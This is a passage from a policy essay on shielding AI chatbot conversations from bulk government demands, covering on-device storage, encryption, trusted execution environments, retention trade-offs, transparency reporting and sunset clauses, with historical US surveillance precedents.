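The drawbacks for users were modest. They could no longer view their timelines on the web, and those who missed the deadline to change their settings risked losing old data, according to The Hacker News' *Google Maps Timeline Data to be Stored Locally on Your Device* (2024). Google also cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three.

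EPIC was sceptical because Google had not kept its 2022 promises about location data and gave no firm date for the new ones. Google did move the data onto users' phones, but there are still ways to obtain people's location data. Users can choose to keep an encrypted backup on Google's servers, so its safety depends on who can get the key. Police can still search a phone, and telephone companies still have records of which masts it used. A future software update could also send the data back to Google.

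Even so, the redesign helps with the problem that mattered most in 1942, a new law that opened data already collected. If Congress gave an agency access to everything Google holds "now or hereafter", the old central store would no longer be there to search. Google also made the change in a calm period. If it had waited until after an attack, a court could have ordered it to preserve the data before the change was finished.

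Pfefferkorn recommends the example to AI companies, but they can copy only part of it. A phone can keep its own location history, but the most capable language models need far more computing power than a phone has. Small models can run entirely on a user's device, so the company need not receive the conversation. With a large model, a company can store the history on the device but still has to process each prompt on its servers. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the user's computer by default, though users can choose cloud storage, where the chats may also inform saved memories.

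### Encryption and sealed hardware

In an encrypted messaging service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Tinfoil (2025), a company that sells private AI services, explains that this does not work the same way for a chatbot because the provider is often the recipient. The provider's model has to read the prompt to answer it.

A company that saves chats can still encrypt them with a key that only the user holds. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "very serious" about encryption, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). That November, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) included on-device encryption in the company's long-term roadmap, to make chats inaccessible even to OpenAI. The company also planned automated safety checks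 that could send serious threats to human reviewers, so it did not intend to make every chat unreadable.

Sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, protects the conversation while the model is reading it. The process has several steps:

1. A chip sets aside part of the computer's memory and encrypts it, so that the company's staff and its other software cannot read what is inside.
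2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program running there.
3. The user's app compares this with the published fingerprint of a program that outsiders have inspected.
4. If the two match, the app sends the prompt in a form that only the sealed program can unlock.
5. The program returns an encrypted answer and erases the text.

A court could not obtain old chats from such a system, because the company would have no readable copy. The protection ends when information leaves the sealed area, for example when the system saves it to an account history or sends it to an outside tool.

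An official could also demand a different program that saves a copy of each new prompt. Its fingerprint would not match the approved one, so an unmodified app would not connect. But the company usually supplies the app too, and could change it. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that companies might weaken voluntary safeguards under government pressure. A public record of every approved fingerprint would make such changes much harder to hide, provided that outsiders checked it.

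It is unclear whether existing law allows the government to force such a change. In 2016 the FBI got an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the question. A new emergency law could expressly authorise such orders, but they would capture only what people wrote from then on.

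### What storing less would cost

The companies have a good safety reason to keep some data. An attacker may ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and neither request may look alarming on its own. Anthropic says it has also seen criminals use stolen customer credentials, which is hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour over time. Anthropic's 30-day rule was unpopular enough to threaten its sales, which is some evidence that the company took the danger seriously.

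Investigators would lose evidence too. Supporters of lawful access argue that a judge has already found probable cause for the warrant, and that investigators could get the evidence if a company had not designed its product to destroy or hide it. The Justice Department has long objected to "warrant-proof" systems on this ground. Supporters think judges and elected lawmakers should decide when to override privacy, and that victims should not have to depend on a company's engineering choice. When Congress expanded surveillance after 2001, its committees argued that officials needed new tools to confront "modern threats".

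This argument is strongest when investigators want one suspect's account. A chat might reveal where a second bomb is, and a company that had erased the chat could not help. The evidence for broad searches is weaker. The Supreme Court accepted that geofence warrants can solve difficult crimes, as one did in Chatrie's case, but noted some uncertainty about how often they work. No technical design allows access only for good reasons, so a company that can find one robber's chats when a judge orders it can also find a whole community's chats if a later Congress requires it.

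People who sue AI companies may also need old chats. Families who blame a chatbot for a death could find that the company had deleted their best evidence. Users can reduce this risk by saving their own copies, and Foushee's bill would require companies to give users, in a readable format, any chats the companies had kept.

The losses to the product seem easier to limit. A chatbot that remembers more is more useful, as Pfefferkorn observes, but it also builds a fuller record of someone's life. A company could store the memories on the user's device and send only the relevant ones with each prompt. It could also train only on chats that people had actively agreed to share. It would then have less data, and probably less varied data, but that loss would fall on the company, and most users might accept it.

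### Notice, counts, logs and expiry dates

EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish how many demands they receive, with bulk orders counted separately. Advance notice would give users a chance to object, which nobody on the Washington list had. But an FBI official can block notice of a national security letter on the day it is sent. A gag that expired after a few months unless a judge renewed it would at least prevent permanent secrecy.

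Published counts can reveal a sudden rise in demands for data, but not when the people making the requests do not report them, as Stuart Rice found under Roosevelt's 1942 rules. Rice could complain, but they still received the data.

A better rule would make reporting a condition of access. A company could refuse to release any data until an independent office, perhaps attached to a court, had recorded the request and given it a number. The record should include how many accounts the request covers, since a single request could produce the entire ancestry list. Congress could still suspend the rule in an emergency, but an agency could not avoid it by failing to report a request.

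Anthropic's data retention practices already provide for something similar for its own staff, a tamper-proof log of every time a reviewer reads a retained business conversation. This is a useful control on employees, but Anthropic keeps the log itself. The history of the Washington list is a good reason to keep a second copy elsewhere, since the evidence turned up in the Commerce Department's files, not the Census Bureau's.

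Expiry dates have a better record than reporting rules because they take effect unless Congress acts. After Section 1402 lapsed in 1947, the Commerce Department could again refuse FBI requests. But Congress can postpone an expiry date, and may do so with little debate. It used a defence spending law to extend Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act from 31 December 2009 to 28 February 2010, and the power then lasted another ten years.

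An emergency law for AI data could also require agencies, once it expired, to destroy the data they had collected, with the independent log showing where the copies had gone. Section 1402 had no such requirement, so the Secret Service did not have to give up the 79 names when the section expired.
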